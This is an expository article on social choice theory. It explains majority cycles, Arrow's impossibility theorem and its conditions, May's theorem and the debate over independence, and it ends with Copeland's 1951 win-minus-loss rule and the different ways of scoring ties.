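# Social welfare functions and Copeland's rule: combining individual preferences into one ordering

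## Preferences, majorities and social orderings

Social choice theory studies how a group, such as an electorate or a committee, can turn its members' conflicting views about several options into a single decision or ranking. The subject goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival methods of voting. It took its modern form around 1950, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked which conditions any method could satisfy, rather than examining methods one at a time. In 1951, the year Arrow's impossibility theorem appeared in book form, the mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed a rule that ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win and lose.

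### Orderings and profiles

The basic object is an *ordering*, a ranking of the options from best to worst in which ties may occur. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) defines an ordering by two axioms about the relation "at least as good as". Completeness requires that for any options x and y, x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both, in which case they tie. A person who cannot compare two options violates this axiom. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x violates transitivity.

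An ordering doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone who slightly prefers x to y may have the same ordering as someone who would give a year's salary to get x instead of y. Arrow left strength out on purpose, because he thought it was meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

A *profile* is the list of all individuals' orderings, one per person. Here is a small one, with the best option on the left:

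- Person 1: x-y-z
- Person 2: y-z-x
- Person 3: z-x-y

Three options have 13 possible orderings: six without ties, six with exactly one tied pair, and one with all three tied. Three people can therefore produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

A *social welfare function*, in Arrow's sense, is a rule that turns every admissible profile into one ordering for the group. Prior knowledge can limit which profiles are admissible. If people are known to rank economic arrangements only by what they themselves consume, the rule need not cover profiles that contradict this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that such a rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a set of instructions, so it can be pictured as a table. With three people, three options and no restriction on profiles, the table has 2,197 rows, each assigning the group one of the 13 orderings.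 There are therefore 13 to the power of 2,197 different social welfare functions, a number with 2,448 digits.

Most social welfare functions are absurd. One always returns the ordering x-y-z, whatever people prefer. Arrow associated this one with Plato and with the belief in a social good that exists independently of what people want. Another always returns person 1's ordering. Both satisfy the definition, which requires only that the output always be an ordering. To get a sensible function, one must add conditions, and Arrow's theorem is about the consequences of adding a few that look harmless.

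Sometimes a group doesn't need a full ranking. A *social choice function* picks a winner, or a set of tied winners, and leaves the other options unranked. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, requires the set of winners to contain at least one option, so the group always gets an answer. A social choice function is enough for electing a mayor, but an ordering is more useful to a hiring committee because its favourite may turn the job down.

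### Three people, three contests

A natural way to build a group ranking is to compare the options two at a time. In a *majority contest* between x and y, n(x,y) is the number of individuals who rank x above y, and n(y,x) is the number who rank y above x. Option x wins if n(x,y) is larger, and its *margin* is then n(x,y) − n(y,x). Individuals who are indifferent between x and y are not included in either number.

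The table shows the three contests for the profile above and for one in which person 3 has switched from z-x-y to z-y-x.

| Contest | Original profile | Person 3 switches to z-y-x |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | x wins 2–1 (persons 1 and 3) | y wins 2–1 (persons 2 and 3) |
| y against z | y wins 2–1 (persons 1 and 2) | y wins 2–1 (persons 1 and 2) |
| z against x | z wins 2–1 (persons 2 and 3) | z wins 2–1 (persons 2 and 3) |

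In the original profile, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by a margin of one. This is a *majority cycle*, which Condorcet described in 1785. Each individual has an ordering, but the majority preferences built from those orderings do not form one. This does not depend on having few voters. If a third of a large electorate holds each ordering, the same cycle occurs with majorities of two thirds.

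A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, explains that this can happen because a cycle always involves several different majorities. In a three-person example, persons 1 and 3 prefer x to y, persons 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and persons 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Talk of what "the majority" wants is misleading here because no single majority holds all three preferences. Each person is on the winning side twice and on the losing side once.

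A cycle differs from a tie. A tie between x and y would mean that the group finds them equally good, whereas in this profile two people out of three prefer x. A social welfare function may still rank all three options as equal, and a social choice function may return all three as tied winners, but either response sets aside three majority preferences.

Arrow had a practical reason for caring about this. In his version of the example, a community chooses among disarmament, cold war and hot war. He supposed that such choices come up repeatedly and that some options will be unavailable on some occasions. A community with an ordering can take whichever available option ranks highest. A community with a cycle can do this when only two options are available, but when all three are, two of its three members would prefer another option to whatever it picks. Arrow thought a real case had recently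 arisen in Congress, which had considered proposals for no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Pairwise majority voting is therefore not a social welfare function unless something rules the troublesome profiles out in advance.

If person 3 keeps z as favourite but swaps x and y, the majority result between x and y reverses and the circle disappears. Option y now beats both x and z, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, an option that wins its majority contest against every other option. The majority results form the ordering y-z-x. Copeland's rule gives the same ordering, since y has won two contests and lost none, z has won one and lost one, and x has lost both. In the original profile, every option has one win and one loss. A method that uses only favourites cannot distinguish the two profiles, because each option is exactly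 one person's favourite in both.

Definitions of a Condorcet winner differ slightly over ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts an option that draws some of its contests but loses none, while Miller requires it to win them all. The stricter definition is convenient because it allows at most one Condorcet winner, since two would each have to beat the other.

A Condorcet winner need not be anybody's favourite. Miller gives an example equivalent to adding a fourth option, v, in second place on each of the original three ballots, which makes them x-v-y-z, y-v-z-x and z-v-x-y. Option v beats each of its rivals by two votes to one, although nobody ranks it first. The other three options still beat one another in a cycle.

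### Two functions with one name

The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term "social welfare function" in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947, before Arrow used the term in a different sense. Pattanaik's *Social Welfare Function* compares the two notions. A Bergson–Samuelson function W assigns a number W(x) to each social state x, where a social state is a description of everything relevant about a society, such as who has which goods and who does how much work. If W(x) is greater than W(y), then x is better for society than y, but the size of the difference has no meaning.

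The numbers that a social welfare function assigns come from value judgements, which somebody has to supply. In the version Samuelson used to derive his results, social welfare depends only on individual utilities, so that W = F(U₁, …, Uₙ), and F rises whenever anyone's utility rises. These conditions leave F almost entirely open. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, defend Bergson and Samuelson against much of the criticism they received, but concede that a function with so little content was useless for making policy.

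Arrow's function takes a profile of individual orderings and returns a group ordering, R = G(R₁, …, Rₙ). It must do this for every admissible profile, which Samuelson considered the decisive difference from Bergson's function. He wrote in 1967 that Bergson needs only one of the 2,197 possible patterns of individual orderings (the number for three people and three options): "It could be any one, but it is only one." If he was right, Arrow's theorem does not apply to Bergson's function, because the theorem depends on comparing the group's orderings across different profiles.

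This defence is weaker than it looks. Amartya Sen and Arrow both replied that if Bergson's function could start from any profile, it has an output for every profile. Written out in full, it is a table with 2,197 rows, like Arrow's, but with no requirement linking one row to another. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept the reply and call the quarrel over the number of profiles a red herring. They still reach Samuelson's conclusion that the theorem left welfare economics untouched, but by a different argument.

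In the three-person example, person 3 switches from z-x-y to z-y-x, but nobody changes their mind about y and z. One of Arrow's conditions requires the group's ranking of y and z to stay the same in such a case. Ian Little, an economist who discussed Arrow's book in 1952, saw no reason for this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) quotes his objection that when tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and that the new order need bear no particular relation to the old one. Counting profiles will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a good function should be like.

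The two notions are formally close. Suppose that W depends only on individual utilities, and that those utilities record only each person's ordering. Then every profile of orderings leads to exactly one social ordering, so, as Pattanaik observes, W already defines an Arrow function. An Arrow function does not always yield such a W, because some orderings of infinitely many options have no numerical representation. Arrow wrote in 1950 that the formal difference was not very important, but *The Death of Welfare Economics* traces a controversy between the two camps of more than fifty years.

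Bergson's and Arrow's functions still differ in purpose. Bergson meant his to express a personal judgement about what would promote society's welfare. Arrow meant his as a "constitution", a procedure for reconciling people's opinions, though he allowed that one could also read it as the rule by which a single observer arrives at a view of social welfare. Pattanaik illustrates the difference with someone who judges that a ban on smoking in all public places would be better than a ban in a few, because 99% of the population think so. This is a sensible answer to the question of what society should do given people's opinions, but an odd defence of a personal judgement about society's welfare, since one expects reasons other than other people's conclusions.

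### What the orderings can stand for

The definitions leave open what it means for a person to rank x above y. Arrow distinguished *tastes*, which concern a person's own consumption, from *values*, which also include general standards such as fairness, and he intended his function to combine values. He doubted that anyone could separate the two sharply, since the pleasure people take in a neighbour's well-kept lawn is much like the pleasure they take in their own. He also denied that formal analysis could decide which preferences ought to count. Most people would say that a householder's dislike of factory smoke is relevant to policy and a dislike of other people's religion is not, but that is a value judgement.

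On the other interpretation, one observer judges social welfare. Pattanaik argues that the individual orderings should then represent how well off people are in each state. It is hard to see why the observer should consult people's opinions.

An ordering can also record a belief, as when judges or experts are trying to find the right answer. One can then ask how often the majority is right, a question that doesn't apply when people simply want different things. Condorcet proved a theorem about the simplest case, a yes-or-no question that each juror independently answers correctly with the same probability, above one half but below 1. If that probability is 0.6, a majority of three jurors is right with probability 0.648, and the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

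The "individuals" can also be criteria. Suppose somebody ranks three job offers x-y-z by pay, y-z-x by working hours and z-x-y by location. If this person prefers whichever offer is better on more criteria, they prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The mathematician Kenneth May used this analogy between criteria and voters in 1954 to explain experiments in which people's choices between pairs of options were cyclical. Other authors have since replaced voters with scientific standards such as simplicity and fit to the data, and William MacAskill applied the framework in 2016 to decisions under normative uncertainty, where the orderings can come from rival moral theories.

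The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that not everything about combining people's preferences carries over to combining criteria, at least when the criteria are moral values. Person 3 might have held a different ordering, which is one reason to want a rule that can handle many profiles. Hurley held that a moral criterion, however, can rank a given set of options in only one way. If so, there is much less reason to require that a rule handle every conceivable profile for a single decision among fixed options. The requirement seems to matter more for someone who wants one policy for weighing criteria across many decisions, since the criteria may rank next year's job offers in any pattern.

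## What makes a social welfare function reasonable

Requiring a rule to handle every possible profile is one of five conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Each looks mild on its own, yet no social welfare function for three or more options satisfies all five. Arrow called his conditions value judgements, so nobody can prove that they are reasonable. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who explained the theorem in a 1957 textbook on game theory, considered conditions reasonable if, in some situations, enough people would accept them to make their consequences worth working out.

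### Arrow's five conditions

*Unrestricted domain* requires the function to return an ordering for every logically possible profile. Arrow's reason was that people may have to choose a procedure before they know anybody's preferences. But they often know something, for instance that everyone cares only about their own consumption. This is a fair objection to the condition, but it does little to weaken Arrow's theorem, because a typical proof needs full variety of preferences over only three of the options.

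*Social ordering* requires the output to be complete and transitive. Arrow first defended this as part of rational choice, and the economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this treated a group as if it were an individual. Arrow gave a better reason in 1963. Without an ordering, the outcome can depend on the path that leads to it. Suppose x is the existing law, y and z are possible replacements, and a legislature's majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Whoever sets the agenda can then determine the law by choosing the order of votes. If the legislature votes on y against x and then on z against the winner, z becomes law. If it votes on z against x and then on y against the winner, y becomes law.

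The *Pareto condition* requires the group to rank x above y whenever everyone does. Arrow thought this hardly debatable, but Amartya Sen disputed it in 1970. In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude have a copy of a scandalous novel. Lewd ranks "Prude reads" first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody reads" last. Prude ranks "nobody reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last. If each may decide about his own reading, society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto condition requires society to do the same, which creates a cycle. Sen concluded that respect for private choices can conflict with respect for unanimity. Several critics have replied that he misdescribed what it is to have a right.

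*Non-dictatorship* rules out any person whose strict preferences the group ordering always matches. Few people have objected to this condition, though Arrow defines a dictator by agreement with the group ordering, not by power over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-person committee on which a conformist called Zelig always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Under majority voting Zelig is always on the winning side, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only copies others. This matters less when the domain is unrestricted, because a dictator must then prevail even in profiles where everybody else disagrees.

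*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how individuals rank x and y. A group can then compare two options without asking what people think of the rest. Pairwise majority voting satisfies this condition, but Borda's method, which ranks options by how many times voters place them above another option, violates it. Suppose person 1 ranks four options x-y-z-w, while persons 2 and 3 rank them y-x-z-w. Option y scores 8 and x scores 7. If person 1 moves y to the bottom, its score falls to 6 and x goes ahead, although nobody has changed how they rank x against y. The main objection to independence is that the rest of a person's ranking may be useful evidence about the pair.

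Arrow's 1951 list, as Luce and Raiffa give it, had two other conditions in place of Pareto. *Positive association* requires that if the group ranks x above y, it still does so after some people move x up their rankings and change nothing else. *Citizens' sovereignty* requires that, for any x and y, at least one profile leads the group to rank x above y. Together with independence, these conditions imply Pareto. By citizens' sovereignty, there is a profile in which the group ranks x above y. If people then move x up until everyone ranks it above y, the group still ranks x above y by positive association. By independence, it must do the same in every other profile where everyone ranks x above y. Arrow thought the two conditions more basic than Pareto, but later versions of the theorem use Pareto because it assumes less.

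### How a decisive group shrinks to one person

Arrow's theorem holds for three or more options and any finite number of people. Luce and Raiffa illustrate the difficulty with two people and three options. One person ranks the options x-y-z and the other ranks them z-x-y. Suppose the function treats the two people alike, so that any pair they disagree about ties. They disagree about x and z and about y and z, so both pairs tie. By transitivity x must then tie with y, even though both people prefer x to y.

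The general proof doesn't assume that the function treats people alike. A group is *decisive* for x over y if the social ordering places x above y whenever every member of the group does, however everyone else ranks them. The Pareto condition makes the group containing everyone decisive for every pair. The proof shows that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

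The proof begins by showing that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose everyone in group G ranks x above y, everyone else ranks y above x, and the social ordering places x above y. By independence, it does so whenever opinion on x and y divides this way. Now suppose everyone in G ranks x above y and y above a third option z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The social ordering places x above y by the previous step and y above z by Pareto, so it places x above z by transitivity. The people outside G could rank x and z in either order, so by independence G is decisive for x over z.

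A similar profile shows that the other option in the pair can also be replaced. If everyone in G ranks z-x-y and everyone else ranks both z and y above x, the social ordering places z above x by Pareto and x above y because G is decisive for x over y. It therefore places z above y, so G is decisive for z over y. Repeating these two moves makes G decisive for every pair.

Now take a decisive group with at least two members, split it into parts A and B, and consider this profile:

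- Everyone in A: x-y-z
- Everyone in B: z-x-y
- Everyone else: y-z-x

These are the three orderings that produced the majority cycle. All members of A and B rank x above y, so the social ordering does too. Only B ranks z above y. If the social ordering also ranks z above y, then B has prevailed against everyone else, and its power to decide extends to every pair. Otherwise, the social ordering ranks y at least as high as z, and since it ranks x above y, it must rank x above z. Only A ranks x above z, so A's power to decide extends to every pair.

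Either way, part of the group is decisive on its own. Because the number of people is finite, repeatedly splitting the decisive part must end with a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The spreading argument shows that a group that wins one contested comparison controls all of them, because independence means that the surrounding preferences cannot affect the result. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the conclusion as a claim about transitivity: a function that satisfies all the other conditions must violate transitivity in some profile. On this view, the cycle that Condorcet found in majority voting is one case of a problem that affects every non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions.

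### Why two options are easier

With only two options, majority rule cannot violate transitivity, and it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule satisfying four conditions of his own. Luce and Raiffa report his examples of rules that violate just one of the four.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates only this condition |
|---|---|---|
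| Decisiveness | Every profile produces a verdict, which may be a tie | Majority rule with no verdict when the votes are equal |
| Anonymity | Exchanging two people's preferences makes no difference | Majority rule with two votes for one person |
| Neutrality | If everyone reverses their preference, the verdict reverses | Option x needs a two-thirds majority, and otherwise y wins |
| Positive responsiveness | If x is winning or tied and one person shifts towards x, then x wins | Only a unanimous vote produces a winner, and anything else is a tie |

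The proof starts from anonymity, which means that the verdict depends only on how many people prefer x, how many prefer y, and how many are indifferent. If equal numbers prefer x and y, the verdict must be a tie, because reversing everyone's preference would leave those numbers unchanged, but by neutrality it would have to reverse any other verdict. Now suppose 60 people prefer x and 40 prefer y. If 20 of the 60 were indifferent instead, x and y would tie with 40 supporters each. If those 20 then switched to preferring x one at a time, positive responsiveness means that the first switch would break the tie in favour of x and the others would keep x ahead. The same reasoning works for any numbers.

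Violating one of May's conditions is sometimes right. A jury that needs a large majority to convict but not to acquit violates neutrality, and the presumption of innocence is a good reason to do so.

The argument does not carry over to three options. If May's conditions apply to each pair separately, they single out pairwise majority voting, which can cycle. If a rule may use whole rankings, similar conditions no longer single out one rule. Borda's method, for example, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to changes in an option's favour. Borda's method and plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, both agree with majority rule when there are two options, but they can disagree with each other when there are three.

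Suppose 34% of voters rank three options x-y-z, 33% rank them y-z-x, and 33% rank them z-y-x. Plurality voting picks x, which 66% of voters rank last. Pairwise majority voting produces the ordering y-z-x. Theorists have extended May's theorem to several options by adding conditions, and different conditions lead to different rules. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) arrives at Minimax, which picks the option whose worst majority defeat is smallest.

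### Ways out of the theorem

One response is to restrict the domain. The economist Duncan Black found the best-known restriction in 1948. A profile is *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite, liking the other options less and less as they get further from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge:

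- Papa: hot-warm-cold
- Mama: cold-warm-hot
- Baby: warm-hot-cold

Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both to cold, so majority voting gives the ordering warm-hot-cold. Black proved that pairwise majority voting always yields an ordering when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, here Baby.

Cycles cannot occur because nobody ranks the middle option last. Suppose majorities preferred cold to hot, hot to warm, and warm to cold. Any two majorities share at least one member, so some bear would prefer cold to hot and hot to warm. This bear would rank warm last, which single-peakedness forbids. A cycle in the opposite direction fails for the same reason. In Arrow's example of disarmament, cold war and hot war, one voter violates single-peakedness by ranking hot war first, disarmament second and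 cold war, the middle course, last.

With an even number of voters, ties can still make the majority preference intransitive. If one voter ranks z-x-y and another ranks y-z-x, then x ties with y, and y ties with z, but both voters prefer z to x. Adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ordering solves this. It is harder to know how often real preferences are single-peaked. Tax rates are a plausible case, since most people probably like a rate less the further it is from their ideal. Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that group discussion can move people's preferences towards this pattern. But candidates and policies often differ in several ways, so there may be no single line on which to place them.

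Relaxing transitivity helps less than one might expect. Suppose strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, so x can tie with y, and y with z, while x ranks above z. This is enough to stop the outcome from depending on the order in which alternatives are compared. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every function satisfying this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions, apart from non-dictatorship, is an oligarchy. This means that there is a group whose strict preferences become society's whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict social preference that goes against their own. If the group has one member, that person is a dictator. If it includes everyone, one dissenter is enough to turn a strict ranking into a tie.

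Dropping the Pareto condition is worse still. It makes room for functions that ignore everyone's preferences, or that always reverse one person's.

Sen thought the real problem was that orderings contain too little information. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce 2021) gives an example. Someone must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children, and four of them prefer x. The chooser then learns that under x those four may each choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child dies of an illness that would be treatable under y. No child's ordering has changed, but there is no longer a good case for x. The independence condition doesn't cause this problem, since there are only two options.

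In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each person's ordering with numbers that measure their welfare. Here is a small case:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| y | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

A utilitarian, who adds up welfare, prefers x. *Maximin*, which ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person, favours y. But if comparisons between people are meaningless, as Arrow believed, we could just as well measure person 2's welfare in units a tenth of the size, which gives 20 under x and 40 under y. The utilitarian then prefers y, and maximin favours x. Numbers alone are therefore not enough, and Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds if they can't be compared between people. Maximin satisfies Arrow's other conditions if welfare levels are comparable, and the utilitarian sum does if gains and losses are comparable.

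According to the Nobel Prize press release on Sen's 1998 award, the older theory also made it impossible to say anything worthwhile about inequality. That is a serious gap if social choice theory includes assessing inequality and poverty, as Sen (1999) said in his Nobel lecture. Comparing people's welfare is still hard. A planner with data on health and income may be able to do it, but it is less feasible for an electorate, because voters may have no common scale for reporting how much they care.

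Grades offer a partial substitute. If everyone grades each option as good, acceptable or poor, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. This works only if the grades mean the same thing to everyone. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that a result much like Arrow's impossibility theorem holds when people's standards may differ widely.

### The quarrel over independence

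Luce and Raiffa thought independence was the only condition that someone who accepts Arrow's problem could dispute, because rejecting any of the others changes the problem. Many later writers have agreed that independence is the one to give up. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four and Final Five elections* (2025) describes it as plausibly too strong and adds that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies it. Copeland's rule doesn't satisfy it either.

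Luce and Raiffa discuss a host who can serve two guests either coffee or tea. One guest prefers coffee and the other prefers tea, so the host asks them to rank a long list of drinks. If the coffee drinker puts tea last, while the tea drinker puts coffee second, the host serves coffee. If the coffee drinker puts tea just below coffee, while the tea drinker puts coffee last, the host serves tea. This change violates independence, because each guest's preference between coffee and tea is the same in both cases. Yet the host seems to have learned something from the full rankings about how strongly each guest prefers one drink to the other.

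The inference is unreliable, though. Luce and Raiffa give another example with a hundred candidates, in which a discerning voter ranks 98 of them between the two that matter. A voter who cares about a single issue sorts all hundred into "for" and "against". The discerning voter has placed many more candidates between the two, but may not feel more strongly about the choice. Voters also have a reason to lie if they know that the extra options are there only to measure their feelings.

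Pearce makes the bolder claim that a rational and sympathetic observer must violate independence. The observer doesn't know what each option would be like for each person, and treats people's orderings as evidence. She has a complete and transitive ranking for every profile, respects unanimous preferences and treats people symmetrically, so nobody is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, her ranking cannot satisfy independence. Pearce concludes that the theorem shows the value of the information that independence excludes. This argument is hard to reject if the aim is to estimate welfare from honest rankings, but it doesn't specify how the observer should use that information, and it doesn't cover people who misreport their preferences.

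Arrow's defences of independence were among his weaker arguments. He imagined a candidate dying after an election, and argued for just deleting the name from every ballot. Suppose two voters rank four candidates x-y-z-w and a third ranks them z-w-x-y. Under Borda's method x beats z by 7 to 5. If y dies, x and z tie at 4 each, even though every voter preferred x to y. This looks absurd, but the example removes a candidate and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, whereas independence compares profiles in which preferences differ.

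Arrow also argued in 1963 that one cannot observe people's preferences over unavailable options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that an option may be available and still count as "irrelevant" in Arrow's sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would exclude voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from the comparison between Al Gore and George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. *Preference Aggregation*, a set of Stanford University course slides, quotes Arrow in 1952 justifying the condition by its "direct appeal to intuition". In 1967 he called it "stricter than desirable".

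In *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition*, Maskin offers a better defence, arguing that independence rules out vote-splitting. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer y to z, and 45 prefer z to y. Under plurality voting, y wins a two-way race. If a third candidate, x, takes 15 first places from y, z wins by 45 to 40. Independence rules out such spoilers because moving x up or down voters' rankings cannot affect the comparison between y and z. But it also rules out much else, and *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin 2022) proposes a weaker condition that still excludes spoilers.

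Strategic voting provides another defence of independence. In the Borda example with four options, person 1 ranks x first and y second, but can make x win by insincerely ranking y last. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters can have any ordering and at least three options can win, every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. Proofs of their theorem connect this weakness to violations of independence. The case for independence is therefore strongest in elections, where voters may be strategic, and weakest when a well-meaning observer has trustworthy rankings.

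### Settling a difference or finding the right answer

Some disputes over these conditions arise because people confuse two purposes. A group may want a fair settlement between people who want different things, or it may want the best estimate of a right answer from fallible judgements. A condition that is reasonable for one purpose can be unreasonable for the other.

May's theorem supports majority rule as a fair way to settle disagreements. Anonymity gives people an equal say, and neutrality prevents the rule from favouring an option in advance. Neither condition depends on whether anyone is likely to be right. A related argument appeals to welfare. If everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule leaves the fewest people disappointed. If the stakes differ, giving people votes in proportion to their stakes produces more total welfare but violates anonymity.

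Condorcet's jury theorem is about estimation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it depends heavily on the assumptions that jurors are competent and judge independently. If jurors are right less than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches zero as the jury grows. If they all follow a few opinion leaders, adding more jurors doesn't help.

Even non-dictatorship looks doubtful as a condition when the goal is estimation. Suppose one juror is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.6 each, all independently. The majority is right with probability 0.792, so the group would do better to let the best juror decide alone. This is a sensible way to find out whether a bridge is safe, though it would be an outrageous way to settle a conflict of interests.

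Unanimity can mislead as well. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting, because each overestimates his chance of winning. Someone who only wants to carry out the men's wishes might let them fight, but their agreement is poor evidence that the duel would be good for them, since it rests on beliefs that cannot both be true.

Independence is difficult to defend when the aim is estimation, because opinions about a third option can be evidence about the other two. Pearce credits the economist Piotr Dworczak with an example from the Bible. Two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon considers giving it to one, giving it to the other, or cutting it in half. Each woman most wants the baby for herself, so their preferences over the first two options are the same whichever of them is the mother. Only the true mother would rather lose the child than see it killed. If Solomon obeyed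 independence, he would have to ignore this difference when deciding which woman should get the baby.

Choosing fairly between two options can also require information about other options. In Marc Fleurbaey's example, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Suppose a group is comparing this division with one that moves an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann, and it prefers divisions in which nobody envies anybody. Ann envies Bob if she would rather swap baskets with him, so the group needs to know how both people feel about swapping. But the swap is a third option, and independence does not allow the group to consider preferences about it when ranking the other two.

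## Copeland's 1951 rule and its forerunners

Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. Arthur Copeland kept the majority contests and gave up independence. He described his rule in *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function* (1951), a set of mimeographed notes for a University of Michigan seminar on applying mathematics to the social sciences. He never published the notes, so most readers know the rule from other people's accounts.

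Copeland worked mainly on probability. According to the Guggenheim Foundation's *Arthur H. Copeland Sr*, he was born in Rochester, New York, in 1898 and received his doctorate from Harvard in 1926. He joined the University of Michigan in 1929, and in 1935 the foundation gave him a one-year fellowship to develop a complete set of postulates for probability theory. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Arthur Herbert Copeland* lists Howard Raiffa among his doctoral students, with a Michigan degree in 1952. Raiffa was therefore finishing his doctorate under Copeland at about the time of the seminar, so *Games and Decisions*, his 1957 textbook with Luce, is a good guide to what the notes contained.

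An earlier description had appeared in print. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, refers readers to a 1954 chapter by the statistician Leo Goodman in the volume *Decision Processes*. Suppes's review *Decision Processes* (1955) traces that volume to another Michigan seminar, held in California in the summer of 1952.

### Wins less losses

As Luce and Raiffa report the rule, each option x receives a number u(x), its *Copeland score*:

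u(x) = (number of options that lose to x) − (number of options that beat x)

Wins and losses come from majority contests between pairs of options, and a tied contest adds nothing to either score. The group ranks the options by their scores, and options with equal scores tie. With m options, the highest possible score is m − 1, for an option that beats every rival, and the lowest is −(m − 1). The scores add up to zero because each contest with a winner adds one point to the winner's score and subtracts one from the loser's.

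Copeland's rule always produces an ordering because it ranks options by numerical score, and such a ranking is complete and transitive. This holds whatever the results of the majority contests, so the rule is a social welfare function with an unrestricted domain. Fishburn and Grossi define a narrower version, a social choice function that picks the option or options with the highest score.

Luce and Raiffa's example starts with the cyclical profile x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, in which all three options score 0. They then add a fourth option, w:

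- Person 1: x-w-y-z
- Person 2: y-z-x-w
- Person 3: w-z-x-y

All six contests end 2–1, with these results:

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Score before w | Score after w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y, w | z | 0 | 1 |
| w | y, z | x | – | 1 |
| y | z | x, w | 0 | −1 |
| z | x | y, w | 0 | −1 |

Options x and y used to tie, but x now ranks above y, even though persons 1 and 3 still prefer x to y and person 2 still prefers y to x. Their scores now differ because x beats w and y loses to w.

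Luce and Raiffa conclude that the rule violates independence, though they think it obviously satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Their example adds an option instead of changing anyone's preferences, but it is easy to fix. Suppose w is available from the start and all three people rank it last. Options x, y and z then each beat w and form a cycle among themselves, so each scores 1. If people now move w up to the positions in the example, x stays at 1 and y falls to −1. Only opinions about w have changed, so this violates independence in Arrow's sense.

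The ordering also conflicts with some of the majorities that produced it. It places x above z, although two out of three people prefer z to x, and it ranks x and w as equal, although two out of three prefer x to w. When majority preferences form a cycle, any ordering must conflict with at least one of them.

### A second index

Luce and Raiffa also describe another index, v(x), which counts individual comparisons instead of majority contests. v(x) is the number of times people rank x above another option minus the number of times they rank it below one. In their example, ten people rank five options, so each option is in 40 comparisons. If x is ranked higher in 25, lower in 7 and equal in 8, then v(x) is 18.

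v(x) adds up x's margins, with defeats counting as negative, whereas u(x) depends only on who won each contest. If 90 people prefer x to y and 10 prefer y to x, the contest adds 80 to v(x) but 1 to u(x). In the example with w, the two indices give the same scores because every margin is one.

*Games and Decisions* does not make clear whether the second index is also Copeland's. Luce and Raiffa first say that Copeland suggested "modifications" of majority rule, and the plural could cover both. But they use the phrase "Copeland's suggestion" only for u, and then introduce v as "another modification". Fishburn also uses Copeland's name only for u, and attributes v, as a generalisation of Borda's method, to Luce and Raiffa and to Duncan Black.

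The arithmetic supports Fishburn's classification. If n people rank m options without ties, v(x) is twice the Borda score of x, minus n(m − 1). Since n(m − 1) is the same for every option, v and the Borda score produce the same ranking. Copeland may have discussed this index in his seminar, but calling it Copeland's rule would be misleading.

### What a tie is worth

Majority contests can tie if the number of voters is even or if some voters are indifferent, and published versions of Copeland's rule score ties differently. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) groups these versions into one family, in which a win earns 1 point, a loss earns 0, and a tie earns each side a fixed amount α between 0 and 1. According to the paper, α is usually one half and sometimes zero. It is 1 in a method that the philosopher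 Ramon Llull devised in the thirteenth century.

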